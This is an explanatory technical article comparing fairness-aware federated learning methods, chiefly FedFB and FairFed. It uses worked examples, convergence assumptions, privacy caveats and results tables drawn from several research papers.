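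After each pass through the data, FairBatch compares the two losses and changes λ by a small fixed step so that batches include more of the group with the higher loss. In the 2,000-person example, P is 0.35 and λ starts at 0.05, the actual share of women with positive labels. A batch of 200 then has, on average, 10 of these women, 60 men with positive labels and 130 people with negative labels. If the model does worse on the women and the step is 0.01, the next batches average 12 women and 58 men with positive labels, and the number of people with negative labels stays at 130. This is the same as giving each of those women a weight of 1.2. The weight keeps rising until the two losses are about equal.

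Roh and colleagues prove that this search works for equal opportunity under certain conditions. As λ increases, the gap in losses first falls and then rises, so it has no false minimum where the search could get stuck, and λ ends up within one step of its best value. The proof assumes that training finds the best model for each λ, and it doesn't cover neural networks in general. It also covers only one sampling rate, whereas equalized odds and demographic parity need two. For these, FairBatch finds the larger of two gaps in loss and adjusts only the rate that affects it.

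### FairBatch's results on pooled data

Roh and colleagues trained logistic regression models ten times on each dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The table gives the largest difference between any group's rate and the overall rate, in percentage points. That difference is smaller than the one between the two groups' rates, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with EOD.

| Dataset and measure | No correction | Fixed weights | FairBatch |
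|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, equal opportunity | 23.9 | 13.7 | 2.2 |
| COMPAS, demographic parity | 19.2 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 5.4 | 13.4 | 1.1 |
| Adult, demographic parity | 12.5 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

On COMPAS, FairBatch had the same accuracy as the uncorrected model, 68.1%. On Adult, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 84.4% when FairBatch targeted equal opportunity and to 82.3% when it targeted demographic parity. Accuracy fell much more on a synthetic dataset, from 88.5% to 79.4%, as FairBatch reduced the demographic parity gap from 25.7 to 4.0 points.

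The federated setting can't fully explain the larger equal opportunity gap that Wang and colleagues found after local reweighting on Adult. Roh and colleagues had all the data in one place, and fixed weights still made the gap larger (third row of the table). Abay and colleagues didn't see the problem, perhaps because they kept only four of Adult's input columns: sex, race, age and education.

Other methods for pooled data came close to FairBatch on some tests. One that repeatedly retrains the model with new weights matched FairBatch's equal opportunity gap on Adult and came within 0.1 points on demographic parity. But it can be slow. On the synthetic dataset, it took 16,000 passes through the data for demographic parity, while FairBatch took 450.

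FairBatch helped neural networks less. Roh and colleagues used it to adjust an existing image-recognition network, ResNet18, to predict people's ages from photographs, with race as the sensitive attribute. The equalized odds gap fell from 31.1 to 22.0 points. Discarding images until the groups were the same size reduced the gap further, to 13.9 points. But in a similar test where the network predicted gender, discarding images cut accuracy from 89.3% to 59.2%.

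### FedFB: the server adjusts the weights

FairBatch needs the subgroup losses for the whole population, which no single client has. Zeng and colleagues noticed that FairBatch's two steps can be split between the clients and the server. The clients do the inner step, training with the current weights, and the server does the outer step, changing the weights. They call this method Federated FairBatch (FedFB).

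Their main version targets demographic parity. Let N(a) be the number of people in group a and N the total. For each subgroup, let S(a, y) be the sum of the losses of its members, divided by N(a). Women are the reference group. Men then have the fairness quantity

F = [S(men, 0) − S(men, 1)] − [S(women, 0) − S(women, 1)] + (share of women with negative labels − share of men with negative labels)

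If the loss counts mistakes, F is exactly the men's approval rate minus the women's. Suppose the current model makes these decisions about the 2,000 applicants:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Negative label, approved by mistake | 40 of 400 | 180 of 900 |
| Positive label, refused by mistake | 40 of 100 | 120 of 600 |
| Approved in total | 100 of 500 (20%) | 660 of 1,500 (44%) |

For men, S is 180/1,500 = 0.12 for negative labels and 120/1,500 = 0.08 for positive ones. For women, both values are 40/500 = 0.08. The share with negative labels is 0.8 for women and 0.6 for men. So F = (0.12 − 0.08) − (0.08 − 0.08) + (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.24, which is the 24-point gap. With more than two groups, every group except the reference group has its own F. In practice, FedFB calculates F from a smooth loss, so F = 0 no longer guarantees equal approval rates.

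F is a sum over people, apart from the fixed label shares, so each client can calculate its own part. One round works as follows:

1. The server sends out the current model and one coefficient, λ(a), for each group.
2. Each client trains on its own examples with the weights that these coefficients imply.
3. Each client calculates its part of F for every group.
4. Secure aggregation gives the server the combined models and the total F, but no client's individual values.
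5. The server updates the coefficients, and the next round begins.

Clients minimise their parts of this loss:

Σₐ [ λ(a) · S(a, 0) + (2N(a)/N − λ(a)) · S(a, 1) ]

Each λ(a) starts at N(a)/N, which gives every example a weight of 1. Lowering λ for women reduces the weight of women with negative labels and increases the weight of women with positive labels, so the model learns to approve more women. The server uses the rule

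λ(a) ← λ(a) + η · μ(a) / ‖μ‖

Here η is the step size. μ(a) is group a's F, except for the reference group, where it is minus the sum of the other groups' F values. ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of all μ values.

In the example, λ starts at 0.25 for women and 0.75 for men, and μ is −0.24 for women and 0.24 for men. Dividing μ by its length gives −0.71 and 0.71. With a step size of 0.1, the new values of λ are 0.18 for women and 0.82 for men. The table shows the resulting weights next to Kamiran and Calders's fixed weights.

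| Subgroup | FedFB after one update | Fixed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Women, positive | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| Women, negative | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Men, positive | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Men, negative | 1.09 | 1.08 |

Both methods move every weight in the same direction here, but FedFB keeps adjusting the weights and would reverse direction if the model began to favour women.

FedFB uses the same kind of summed contributions as FedGFT, but changes how much each example counts instead of adding a penalty. Zeng and colleagues also give versions for equal opportunity and equalized odds, in which the server compares the groups' average losses among people with the same label.

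FedFB needs more than one number per group. To calculate its part of F, a client needs each group's size across the whole federation, which it divides by, and the groups' overall shares of negative labels. The algorithm assumes these figures are known, so someone has to collect them before training.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Zeng and colleagues prove that FedFB's coefficients approach the values that minimise the square of F, with high probability. The theorem applies to two groups and assumes that:

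- each client's loss is smooth and strongly convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point
- the random variation in the clients' training steps is limited
- the server's steps shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum has no limit
- the clients train for an unlimited number of rounds between updates of the coefficients.

Under the last assumption, FedAvg finds the best model for the current coefficients before the server changes them. In practice, Zeng and colleagues update the coefficients every round to save computation, and their experiments have only ten rounds. Most of their experiments also use neural networks, which don't have bowl-shaped losses. So the theorem shows that the update rule changes the coefficients in a sensible direction, but it doesn't guarantee the results of the experiments.

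With two groups, dividing by the length of μ leaves only the sign of F, so for a given step size the server makes the same change whether the gap is 24 points or 0.1. If the steps didn't shrink, the server would keep overshooting once the gap was small.

Even under all these assumptions, the theorem applies only to F calculated from the smooth loss on the training data. It doesn't bound the gap in actual decisions about new people, or how much accuracy falls.

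### How well FedFB worked

Zeng and colleagues compared FedFB with FedAvg and with their three earlier schemes, all of which used FairBatch for the fairness correction. They used very small neural networks and deliberately split the data so that clients held records of different kinds of people. Adult and COMPAS were each split between two clients, and Bank, a dataset of bank customers, was split among three. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then the demographic parity gap in percentage points, again measured from the overall rate. Both are averaged over five runs.

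| Method | Synthetic | Adult | COMPAS | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no correction | 88.6%, 40.6 | 82.9%, 15.3 | 65.5%, 16.7 | 89.8%, 2.6 |
| One-shot ensemble | 72.7%, 24.8 | 82.5%, 3.4 | 62.0%, 8.8 | 89.2%, 1.4 |
| Local fair training with FedAvg | 82.3%, 30.5 | 80.1%, 12.3 | 59.5%, 5.9 | 89.3%, 1.7 |
| FedFB | 72.5%, 5.1 | 80.4%, 2.8 | 60.6%, 8.6 | 88.3%, 0.0 |
| Pooled training | 72.6%, 2.8 | 81.4%, 1.0 | 61.6%, 3.6 | 88.3%, 0.0 |

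FedFB's clearest success is on the synthetic data, where its demographic parity gap was about a fifth of the ensemble's. It lost a lot of accuracy, but pooled training lost almost as much, so most of the loss came from enforcing demographic parity on these data rather than from keeping the clients' data separate.

On Adult, FedFB reduced the gap from 15.3 to 2.8 points, while accuracy fell from 82.9% to 80.4%. The ensemble's gap was slightly larger, at 3.4 points, but its accuracy was 82.5% and it reveals less about clients' data. FedFB's main advantage here is that its gap varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points compared with 2.8 for the ensemble. A federation that trained only one ensemble could therefore get one much less fair than the average.

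On COMPAS, local fair training with FedAvg had a smaller gap than FedFB (5.9 points against 8.6) but was about one percentage point less accurate. The ensemble had almost the same gap as FedFB and was more accurate. Sharing global statistics brought no clear benefit in this test.

The perfect fairness score on Bank is probably less impressive than it looks. About 88% of the people in Bank have the same label, so a model that predicted that label for everyone would be about 88% accurate, like both FedFB and pooled training. It would also have no fairness gap, but it couldn't tell customers apart.

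FedFB did better with logistic regression, which is closer to the theorem's assumptions. On Adult, it had a gap of 0.2 points and an accuracy of 82.0%, compared with 3.2 points and 81.9% for the ensemble. But local fair training had a smaller gap than FedFB on COMPAS (5.3 points against 5.9), and the ensemble had a smaller gap on Bank (0.8 against 1.1).

The rows are harder to compare because of how Zeng and colleagues tuned the methods. They tried eight step sizes for FedFB and kept the one that gave the fairest results, so the table shows FedFB at the fair end of its range. A different setting might have been more accurate but less fair. Comparing the methods at the same fairness gap would show more clearly which is best.

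Zeng and colleagues also varied how much the clients differed in the synthetic data. FedFB's gap was 5.8 points when the clients were similar, 5.1 with moderate differences and 1.3 with large ones. This fits the theory, because F doesn't depend on how the people are divided among the clients. They also varied the number of clients, and the gap was 4.7 points with two, 5.1 with three and 0.5 with four. These federations are all tiny, so the experiments give little evidence of how FedFB would work with hundreds of clients, many of which might be missing from any given round.

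### Why ten bits are not a privacy guarantee

Clients in FedFB send fairness quantities as well as models, and these quantities may reveal something about the clients' data. To limit this, Zeng and colleagues tested a variant that rounds each quantity to one of 1,024 evenly spaced values, which takes ten bits to send. The variant still worked well on the synthetic data.

Rounding limits how much a message can reveal, but not what it reveals or about whom. Suppose a client uses ten bits to report the approval rate for its 500 female applicants on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model approves 100 of them, the rate is 0.200 and the client sends level 205. If the model approved one more, the rate would be 0.202 and the client would send level 207. Someone who knew the decisions about the other 499 women could therefore work out the decision about the last one.

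Differential privacy rules this out by requiring randomness. Rounding is deterministic, so in this example changing one record raises the probability of sending level 207 from 0 to 1, which violates differential privacy for every value of epsilon. Coarser rounding would make such changes rarer, but some pairs of datasets that differ in one record would still produce different levels.

The limit also applies to each round separately, so a client that takes part in ten rounds can send 100 bits about each quantity. The limit covers only the fairness quantities, not the client's model, though secure aggregation helps to protect both.

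Adding suitable random noise before rounding would give a differential privacy guarantee for the fairness quantities. Sending fewer bits would not, even if each client's data affected only a single bit. With two groups, the server needs only the sign of the total F, which shows which group has the higher rate. When the two rates are almost equal, changing one person's record can change that sign.

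## How does FairFed decide how much each client counts?

FairFed makes a model fairer by changing how much each client's model counts in the server's average, whereas FedFB changes how much each example counts. In each round, FairFed shifts weight towards clients where the shared model's local EOD is close to its global EOD. Clients can debias their own data or training however they like. Ezzeldin and colleagues say one aim of the design is to avoid making clients report how the model performs on each subgroup, which FedFB requires.

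### The steps of a round

Before training, each client counts its creditworthy women and creditworthy men. Secure aggregation gives the server the totals for the whole federation, and the server sends these to the clients. Each client's starting weight is its share of all the examples, as in FedAvg. A round then goes as follows:

1. The server sends out the current model. Each client tests it on its own data and works out its local EOD, its local accuracy and its contribution to the global EOD.
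2. Secure aggregation adds up the contributions, which gives the global EOD. It also gives the model's accuracy across all clients. The server sends both figures to the clients.
3. Each client calculates its mismatch, which is the absolute difference between its local EOD and the global EOD. A second secure aggregation gives the average mismatch.
4. Each client updates its own aggregation weight.
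5. Each client trains the model with its chosen debiasing method and multiplies the resulting parameters by its new weight. A third secure aggregation gives the server the sum of these weighted models and the sum of the weights. The server divides the first by the second to get the new shared model.

The update in step 4 is:

new weight = old weight − β × (mismatch − average mismatch)

FairFed raises the weight of clients whose mismatch is below average and lowers the weight of those above average. The fairness budget β sets how far the weights can move in one round. If β is zero, the weights never change and FairFed is the same as FedAvg.

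The contribution in step 1 is a difference between two fractions:

contribution = (creditworthy women approved at this client / creditworthy women at all clients) − (creditworthy men approved at this client / creditworthy men at all clients)

FedGFT, the method from Wang and colleagues, adds up the same kind of contributions but uses the total to change how clients train, while FairFed uses its total only to set the weights.

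The server never sees an individual client's EOD, weight or model, although the sums may still reveal something about the clients. In an earlier version of the method, clients sent their local EODs and contributions directly to the server.

Each update starts from the client's previous weight, so clients have to store their weights between rounds. The totals collected before training also have to stay correct. Banks or hospitals can meet both conditions more easily than phones can.

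### One round with three banks

Suppose three banks have 50%, 30% and 20% of the records, and β is 1. The invented counts below show how the current model treats each bank's creditworthy customers.

| | Large bank | Medium bank | Small bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Creditworthy women approved | 360 of 600 | 175 of 250 | 120 of 150 |
| Creditworthy men approved | 400 of 500 | 225 of 300 | 140 of 200 |
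| Local EOD | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Contribution to global EOD | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Mismatch | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mismatch minus average | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.09 |
| New weight | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

The federation has 1,000 creditworthy women and 1,000 creditworthy men, so the large bank's contribution is 360/1,000 − 400/1,000 = −0.04. The three contributions add up to a global EOD of −0.11. Averaging the local EODs in proportion to the banks' sizes would wrongly give −0.095. The small bank's contribution is negative even though the model favours women there, because the bank has 20% of the creditworthy men but only 15% of the creditworthy women.

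The mismatches average 0.12. The large bank's mismatch is 0.03 below average, so its weight rises from 0.50 to 0.53. The medium bank's weight rises by 0.06 and the small bank's falls by 0.09. The changes always cancel out, so the weights still add up to 1.

### Weight goes to resemblance, not fairness

The large bank gains weight although it has the widest gap between women and men. The small bank has a gap half as wide but loses almost half its weight because its gap runs in the other direction. Even a bank with no gap would have a mismatch of 0.11 when the global EOD is −0.11, so FairFed would treat it less favourably than the large bank. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a different weighting rule, criticises FairFed for this and points out that a dishonest client could gain weight by training its model to match the global EOD.

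The rule makes more sense if all the clients debias their models. Ezzeldin and colleagues rely on the clients that resemble the whole federation to steer the shared model towards global fairness through local debiasing. In the example, the model disadvantages women on the large bank's data, so a method such as FairBatch would push the model in women's favour there. At the small bank, the same method would push it in men's favour and widen the global gap. Giving the small bank less weight could therefore help. This argument is weaker for reweighting, whose fixed weights don't respond to the current model.

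If clients don't debias their models, the argument fails. The small bank's data might then be the main influence pushing the model to approve more women, and FairFed would give that data less weight. In an experiment on Adult, Ezzeldin and colleagues varied the share of clients that used local reweighting. FairFed needed 40% of them to do so before it beat ordinary averaging with local debiasing, and more than 60% to beat global reweighting as well. They conclude that fairness-aware aggregation isn't enough by itself.

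A client's local EOD also doesn't measure whether its training makes the model fairer, because the client calculates it from the shared model before training. Two banks with the same local EOD get the same change in weight, even if one then corrects the bias and the other makes it worse.

FairFed can also measure a large global gap without changing any client's weight. In the college example, both departments have a local EOD of zero and the global EOD is −0.48. Both mismatches are therefore 0.48, which is also the average, so neither weight changes. Trivedi and colleagues give a more extreme, computer-checked example in which the global EOD is 0.98 and no client has a local gap.

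### When a weight falls below zero

Each round's change adds to the previous ones. If the three banks had the same mismatches again, the small bank's weight would go from 0.11 to 0.02 and then to −0.07. With a negative weight, the server would subtract part of the small bank's model, so the new shared model would be 0.59 times the large bank's model plus 0.48 times the medium bank's, minus 0.07 times the small bank's.

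A larger β could make a weight negative in a single round. In the example, the small bank's new weight is 0.20 − 0.09β, which is negative if β is above about 2.2. Ezzeldin and colleagues tested values from 0.01 to 5 on the Adult dataset, and at 5 the small bank's weight would be −0.25. In their tests, higher values generally brought the EOD closer to zero but reduced accuracy.

The published formula sets no lower limit on a client's weight. According to Trivedi and colleagues, the standard implementation replaces negative weights with zero. In the example, the large and medium banks would then have 55% and 45% of the total weight, and the small bank's customers would have no influence on the shared model. If those customers included most of the federation's members of a minority group, the method could exclude the group it is meant to protect.

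The formula lets a client with zero weight regain it, although Trivedi and colleagues say that it can't. The client can still test the shared model, and it regains weight if its mismatch falls below the average. Until then, it can't influence the model.

They also saw a client's weight reach zero in an experiment with three clients and credit card data from Taiwan. That client was deliberately training a biased model. However, they replaced FairFed's exact global EOD with an average of the local gaps' sizes, ignoring each gap's direction and giving larger clients more weight in the average. In the three-bank example, that calculation would raise the small bank's weight to 0.23 instead of lowering it to 0.11. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how often the published rule would exclude a client, although the algebra shows that it can.

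Small clients' weights change the most in proportion to their starting values, because the size of the change doesn't depend on the size of the client. In Ezzeldin and colleagues' census experiment, Wyoming has 3,064 of the 1,664,500 records, so its starting weight is about 0.002. With β at 1, a mismatch 0.05 above the average would push that weight well below zero in one round, while a mismatch 0.05 below the average would raise it to about 0.052, nearly half of California's starting weight.

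Small clients' local EODs are also noisier, so these clients may gain or lose weight by chance. Ezzeldin and colleagues found that FairFed generally worked better on the Adult dataset with five clients than with ten, and they suggest that this noise was the reason.

The earlier version of FairFed avoided negative weights by multiplying each client's share of the data by e^(−β × mismatch) and then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. Under this rule, the three banks would have weights of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.18. A weight can shrink but never reach zero, clients with little data keep small weights, and changes don't build up from round to round.

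### Clients with only one group

A client can't calculate a local EOD if it has no creditworthy women or no creditworthy men. FairFed then uses the difference between the client's accuracy and the overall accuracy as that client's mismatch. If the model is 83% accurate at a bank with only male customers and 80% accurate overall, the bank's mismatch is 0.03. The formula treats this the same as an EOD mismatch of 0.03, although the two numbers measure different things.

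Ezzeldin and colleagues tested this fallback by splitting the Adult dataset among five clients, two with only women and three with only men. As expected, local reweighting was no better than FedAvg. Global reweighting improved the EOD by 15%, and FairFed improved it by 27%.

No client in this test could calculate a local EOD, so the weights depended entirely on accuracy and would have been the same whatever the global EOD was. The improvement is real for these data, but the rule gives no reason to expect it on other data. Favoring clients whose accuracy is close to the average could just as easily give more weight to clients whose models widen the gap.

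### Results on Adult and COMPAS

The main experiments used five clients, with sex as the sensitive attribute on Adult and race on COMPAS. Ezzeldin and colleagues randomly decided what share of each group went to each client, using a parameter called α to control how uneven the shares were. The clients differed greatly at α = 0.1 and were nearly identical at α = 5,000. In one example split of COMPAS at α = 0.1, a client had 3,286 people from one group and one from the other.

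The FairFed paper combined FairFed with three local methods: reweighting, FairBatch and fair representations (which change the input data before training). For comparison, it ran the same local methods with ordinary averaging and reported only the best result. It also tested global reweighting without privacy noise, and FedFB. The table shows average EODs on Adult over 20 runs, and accuracy when the clients differed most.

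| Method | α = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 5,000 | Accuracy at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −0.174 | −0.173 | −0.176 | −0.179 | −0.180 | 83.5% |
| Best local method | 0.052 | −0.009 | −0.006 | −0.013 | 0.014 | 83.1% |
| Global reweighting | −0.030 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 83.4% |
| FedFB | −0.019 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.012 | −0.012 | 82.5% |
| FairFed with reweighting | −0.017 | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 83.0% |
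| FairFed with FairBatch | −0.020 | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.005 | −0.004 | 82.9% |
| FairFed with fair representations | 0.023 | −0.009 | −0.071 | −0.174 | −0.187 | 82.4% |

FairFed helped most when the clients differed most. With reweighting, it cut the EOD by 90%, from −0.174 to −0.017, and accuracy fell by half a percentage point. The paper's text gives these changes as 93% and 0.3%, which don't match its table. The best local method overcorrected, so the model favoured women by about 5 points.

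FairFed's lead over the methods that share group statistics was much smaller. FedFB's EOD was −0.019, compared with −0.017 for FairFed, and its accuracy was half a point lower. In another set of runs with the same configurations, FairFed's EOD at this level was −0.002, so differences of one or two points between methods may be due to chance.

The averages may also hide large gaps in individual runs. The EODs can be positive or negative, so runs at +0.10 and −0.10 average to zero. Without the spread across the 20 runs, we can't tell whether an average of 0.001 means that every model was nearly fair.

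When the clients were nearly identical, FairFed with reweighting had an EOD of 0.013, compared with 0.014 for the best local method. We would expect such a small difference because similar clients have similar mismatches, so FairFed barely changes their weights.

With fair representations, FairFed's EOD was −0.187, slightly worse than FedAvg's −0.180. Fair representations probably didn't correct the true positive rates, so FairFed had no useful local correction to build on. The aggregation rule probably didn't cause the gap, because it has almost no effect when clients are this similar.

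The improvements on COMPAS were smaller:

| Method | α = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 5,000 | Accuracy at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −0.065 | −0.071 | −0.067 | −0.076 | −0.078 | 67.4% |
| Best local method | −0.055 | −0.051 | −0.054 | −0.038 | −0.035 | 66.6% |
| Global reweighting | −0.060 | −0.065 | −0.066 | −0.076 | −0.077 | 67.3% |
| FedFB | −0.062 | −0.061 | −0.063 | −0.077 | −0.072 | 67.4% |
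| FairFed with reweighting | −0.057 | −0.065 | −0.053 | −0.067 | −0.061 | 67.2% |
| FairFed with FairBatch | −0.048 | −0.048 | −0.049 | −0.035 | −0.031 | 65.9% |
| FairFed with fair representations | 0.037 | 0.023 | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.039 | 66.1% |

FairFed with reweighting did no better than the best local method at most levels. With FairBatch it did better at every level, but by less than one percentage point. When the clients differed most, FairFed with FairBatch was 1.5 points less accurate than FedAvg. Fair representations gave the smallest gap at three of the five levels but reversed its direction.

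### Census and hospital data

Ezzeldin and colleagues also tested FairFed on data that were already divided by place or job. In the larger test, the task was to predict from 2018 US census survey data whether people earned more than $50,000. Each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico was a client, and the sensitive attribute was race, recorded as white or non-white. White people made up 26% of the records in Hawaii but 96% in Vermont.

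The smaller test used sensor data from nursing staff at a Los Angeles hospital to predict whether their stress on a given day was above their own average. The clients were day-shift nurses, night-shift nurses and nursing assistants, with 1,560 records between them. Sex was the sensitive attribute.

| Data and method | Accuracy | EOD | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, FedAvg | 80.0% | −0.062 | −0.102 |
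| Census, local reweighting | 80.0% | −0.066 | −0.106 |
| Census, FairFed with reweighting | 79.9% | −0.050 | −0.089 |
| Hospital, FedAvg | 56.7% | −0.199 | −0.166 |
| Hospital, local reweighting | 56.7% | −0.064 | −0.041 |
| Hospital, FairFed with reweighting | 55.6% | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The census result is the better evidence for FairFed, because the data are plentiful and the differences between clients are real. Local reweighting slightly widened both gaps, while FairFed narrowed them and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. But most of the bias remained, and the EOD fell by about a fifth, much less than on the artificially divided Adult data.

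The census results also give a reason to doubt that accuracy can substitute for fairness. In a variant meant to make accuracy more even across clients, accuracy made up 80% of each client's mismatch and fairness 20%. This variant had an EOD of −0.074 on the census data, worse than FedAvg without any correction, though it still did well on the hospital data, with an EOD of −0.013.

FairFed almost eliminated the EOD on the hospital data, and accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. The paper's text gives the fall as 2.6%, but even the relative fall is only 1.9%. Local reweighting had already removed about two-thirds of the EOD without reducing accuracy.

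This result is also fragile because the dataset is small. Only about 360 records come from men, and about 170 of those have positive labels if men had high-stress days as often as the staff overall. Even if the test included every record, changing the model's predictions for two of those 170 would move the EOD by more than a percentage point.

The hospital model was also barely useful. About 53% of the records have a negative label, so a model that never predicted high stress would be about 53% accurate, compared with 55.6% for FairFed. Such a model would also have an EOD of zero.

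## Which methods hold up when others test them?

FairFed and FedFB both reduce unfairness when other researchers test them, but neither is consistently better. In the first comparisons, each method's designers found their own method better. In later tests, methods that adjust a model's decisions after training left smaller gaps between groups than either did, with similar or higher accuracy.

### FairFed against FedFB

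The two teams used the same datasets and the same way of dividing them, but they measured different things.

| | Test in the FairFed paper | Test in the FedFB paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness measure | EOD | Demographic parity gap |
| Data | Adult and COMPAS, with each group shared out unevenly at random | The same |
| Model | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |
| FairFed's results | New runs | Copied from the 2021 version of the FairFed paper |
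| Step sizes tried for FedFB | 0.001 to 0.02 | 0.001 to 2 |

The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement. On the Adult dataset with very different clients (α = 0.1), Ezzeldin and colleagues found that FairFed with reweighting and FedFB were nearly tied on EOD, at −0.017 and −0.019. The same FedFB models had a smaller demographic parity gap, at 9.3 points against FairFed's 11.6. When the clients were nearly identical, FairFed had the smaller demographic parity gap, at 10.8 points against 15.6.

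A method's fairness target can affect its results more than the choice of method. On COMPAS at α = 0.1, FedFB had a demographic parity gap of 13.3 points when Ezzeldin and colleagues targeted equal opportunity, but only 0.6 points when Zeng and colleagues targeted demographic parity. Step size may also have contributed to the difference. FedFB changes its coefficients by roughly one step per update, so the steps of 0.02 or less in the FairFed paper may have been too small to close the gap, which could be why FedFB hardly improved the EOD on COMPAS there.

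The table shows Zeng and colleagues' comparison, with accuracy first and then the demographic parity gap in points.

| | α = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, FairFed | 77.5%, 2.1 | 79.4%, 3.7 | 81.9%, 6.1 | 82.4%, 6.5 | 82.4%, 6.5 |
| Adult, FedFB | 79.9%, 4.2 | 76.9%, 3.4 | 77.2%, 3.8 | 82.2%, 6.3 | 76.9%, 6.0 |
| COMPAS, FairFed | 59.4%, 4.8 | 58.6%, 4.0 | 60.8%, 7.2 | 63.6%, 10.8 | 64.0%, 11.5 |
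| COMPAS, FedFB | 66.8%, 0.6 | 65.5%, 1.1 | 66.5%, 2.6 | 67.2%, 3.2 | 66.6%, 0.4 |

On COMPAS, FedFB was both fairer and more accurate than FairFed at every level. On Adult, its smaller gaps sometimes came with much lower accuracy. At α = 5,000, its gap was half a point smaller than FairFed's, but its accuracy was 5.5 points lower, at 76.9%. About 76% of people in Adult have the low-income label, so predicting a low income for everyone would be almost as accurate.

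Zeng and colleagues copied FairFed's figures, so the two methods didn't run on the same random splits. The figures also predate FairFed's current weighting rule.

### Choosing thresholds after training

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution-Free Fair Federated Learning with Small Samples*, tested both methods alongside their own, FedFaiREE. It takes a finished model and gives each group its own approval threshold. The user chooses a limit for the EOD, such as 10 points, and a confidence level, such as 95%. The method then has three steps:

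1. Each client scores its own records and sends the server a compressed summary of the scores in each subgroup.
2. The server looks for pairs of thresholds that have less than a 5% chance of exceeding the limit.
3. From these, it picks the pair with the lowest estimated error.

The second step works for any distribution of scores. Suppose a bank has scores for 99 creditworthy women and sets the threshold at the 25th lowest. If ties are rare, the share of future creditworthy women who will score below it follows a Beta(25, 75) distribution, with a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. With 999 scores and a threshold at the 250th lowest, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 points. FedFaiREE combines these distributions across clients, so it leaves a wider safety margin when there are few records. It assumes that each client's future applicants resemble its past ones,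 and that each client's share of future applicants is known to the server.

Yin and colleagues ran each method 100 times with small neural networks. The table shows accuracy and the average absolute EOD in points, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. The limit was 10 points on Adult and 15 on COMPAS.

| Training method | Adult, before | Adult, after FedFaiREE | COMPAS, before | COMPAS, after FedFaiREE |
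|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84.4%, 13.1 | 84.3%, 3.8 | 66.2%, 12.6 | 65.9%, 5.1 |
| FedFB | 85.0%, 5.7 | 85.0%, 3.6 | 64.2%, 10.7 | 64.1%, 6.2 |
| FairFed | 84.2%, 6.9 | 84.1%, 3.7 | 64.8%, 9.7 | 64.5%, 4.7 |

Before the FedFaiREE correction, FedFB was slightly fairer on Adult and FairFed was slightly fairer on COMPAS. Both were less reliable than the near-zero averages in the FairFed paper suggest. With either method, one run in 20 on Adult had a gap of nearly 12 points or more. With FedFaiREE, 95% of runs stayed within the limit on both datasets.

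After the correction, it made little difference whether the model came from FedAvg, FedFB or FairFed. On COMPAS, corrected FedAvg was about 1.5 points more accurate than the other two. It also did better on US census data with each state as a client, where it had an accuracy of 80.6% and a gap of 4.1 points, compared with 77.3% and 9.2 points for FairFed. In these tests, a federation that could set separate thresholds for each group had little reason to use fairness-aware training as well. But separate thresholds require the organisation to know each person's group when it makes a decision.

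### Setting limits on global and local gaps

FedFACT lets a federation set limits on both the global gap and each client's local gap. It looks for the most accurate classifiers that satisfy

| global gap | ≤ ξ_global and | local gap at client k | ≤ ξₖ, for every client k

One version works during training, attaching a penalty to each limit and raising it while the gap is too large. The penalties determine how much each kind of mistake counts, so refusing a creditworthy woman might count more than refusing a creditworthy man. Each client's final classifier blends the shared model with a local one. The other version adjusts a finished model. With two possible decisions, this means setting a separate threshold for each group at each client.

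*FedFACT* (2025) compares both versions with FairFed and FedFB on four datasets, including ENEM, which comes from Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The table shows the results when the link between group and label varied between clients. Each cell gives accuracy, the global demographic parity gap and the largest local gap. The gaps are in points, measured from the overall rate and averaged over five runs.

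| Method | COMPAS | Adult | CelebA | ENEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 69.1%, 25.1, 40.4 | 85.3%, 16.0, 23.6 | 89.9%, 13.6, 17.4 | 72.4%, 18.2, 30.7 |
| FairFed | 61.9%, 18.3, 24.5 | 81.9%, 10.7, 12.8 | 82.5%, 6.7, 14.2 | 63.8%, 9.2, 24.1 |
| FedFB | 60.2%, 12.8, 13.3 | 81.1%, 9.5, 10.1 | 86.0%, 11.2, 12.8 | 68.8%, 6.7, 23.2 |
| FedFACT, during training | 61.4%, 6.8, 7.9 | 81.2%, 0.6, 2.4 | 86.4%, 3.6, 6.3 | 65.6%, 0.4, 1.8 |
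| FedFACT, after training | 64.4%, 4.1, 6.8 | 81.3%, 0.5, 2.9 | 87.8%, 0.9, 2.5 | 70.9%, 0.7, 2.1 |

FedFB had a smaller global gap than FairFed on every dataset except CelebA, and a smaller worst local gap on all four. The same pattern appeared when clients differed only in their mix of groups. This is the best independent evidence for FedFB over FairFed, although measuring demographic parity favors FedFB, whose main version targets it.

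On ENEM, FedFB's global gap was only 6.7 points, but one client had a gap of 23.2 points, which the global figure alone doesn't show.

FedFACT left much smaller gaps than FairFed or FedFB, but the comparison probably exaggerates its lead. FairFed was 7 points less accurate than FedAvg on COMPAS in this comparison, whereas its largest loss in its designers' main tests was 1.8 points. Different settings might have improved FairFed's results. FedFACT also gives each client its own classifier, while FairFed and FedFB must use one model for all clients.

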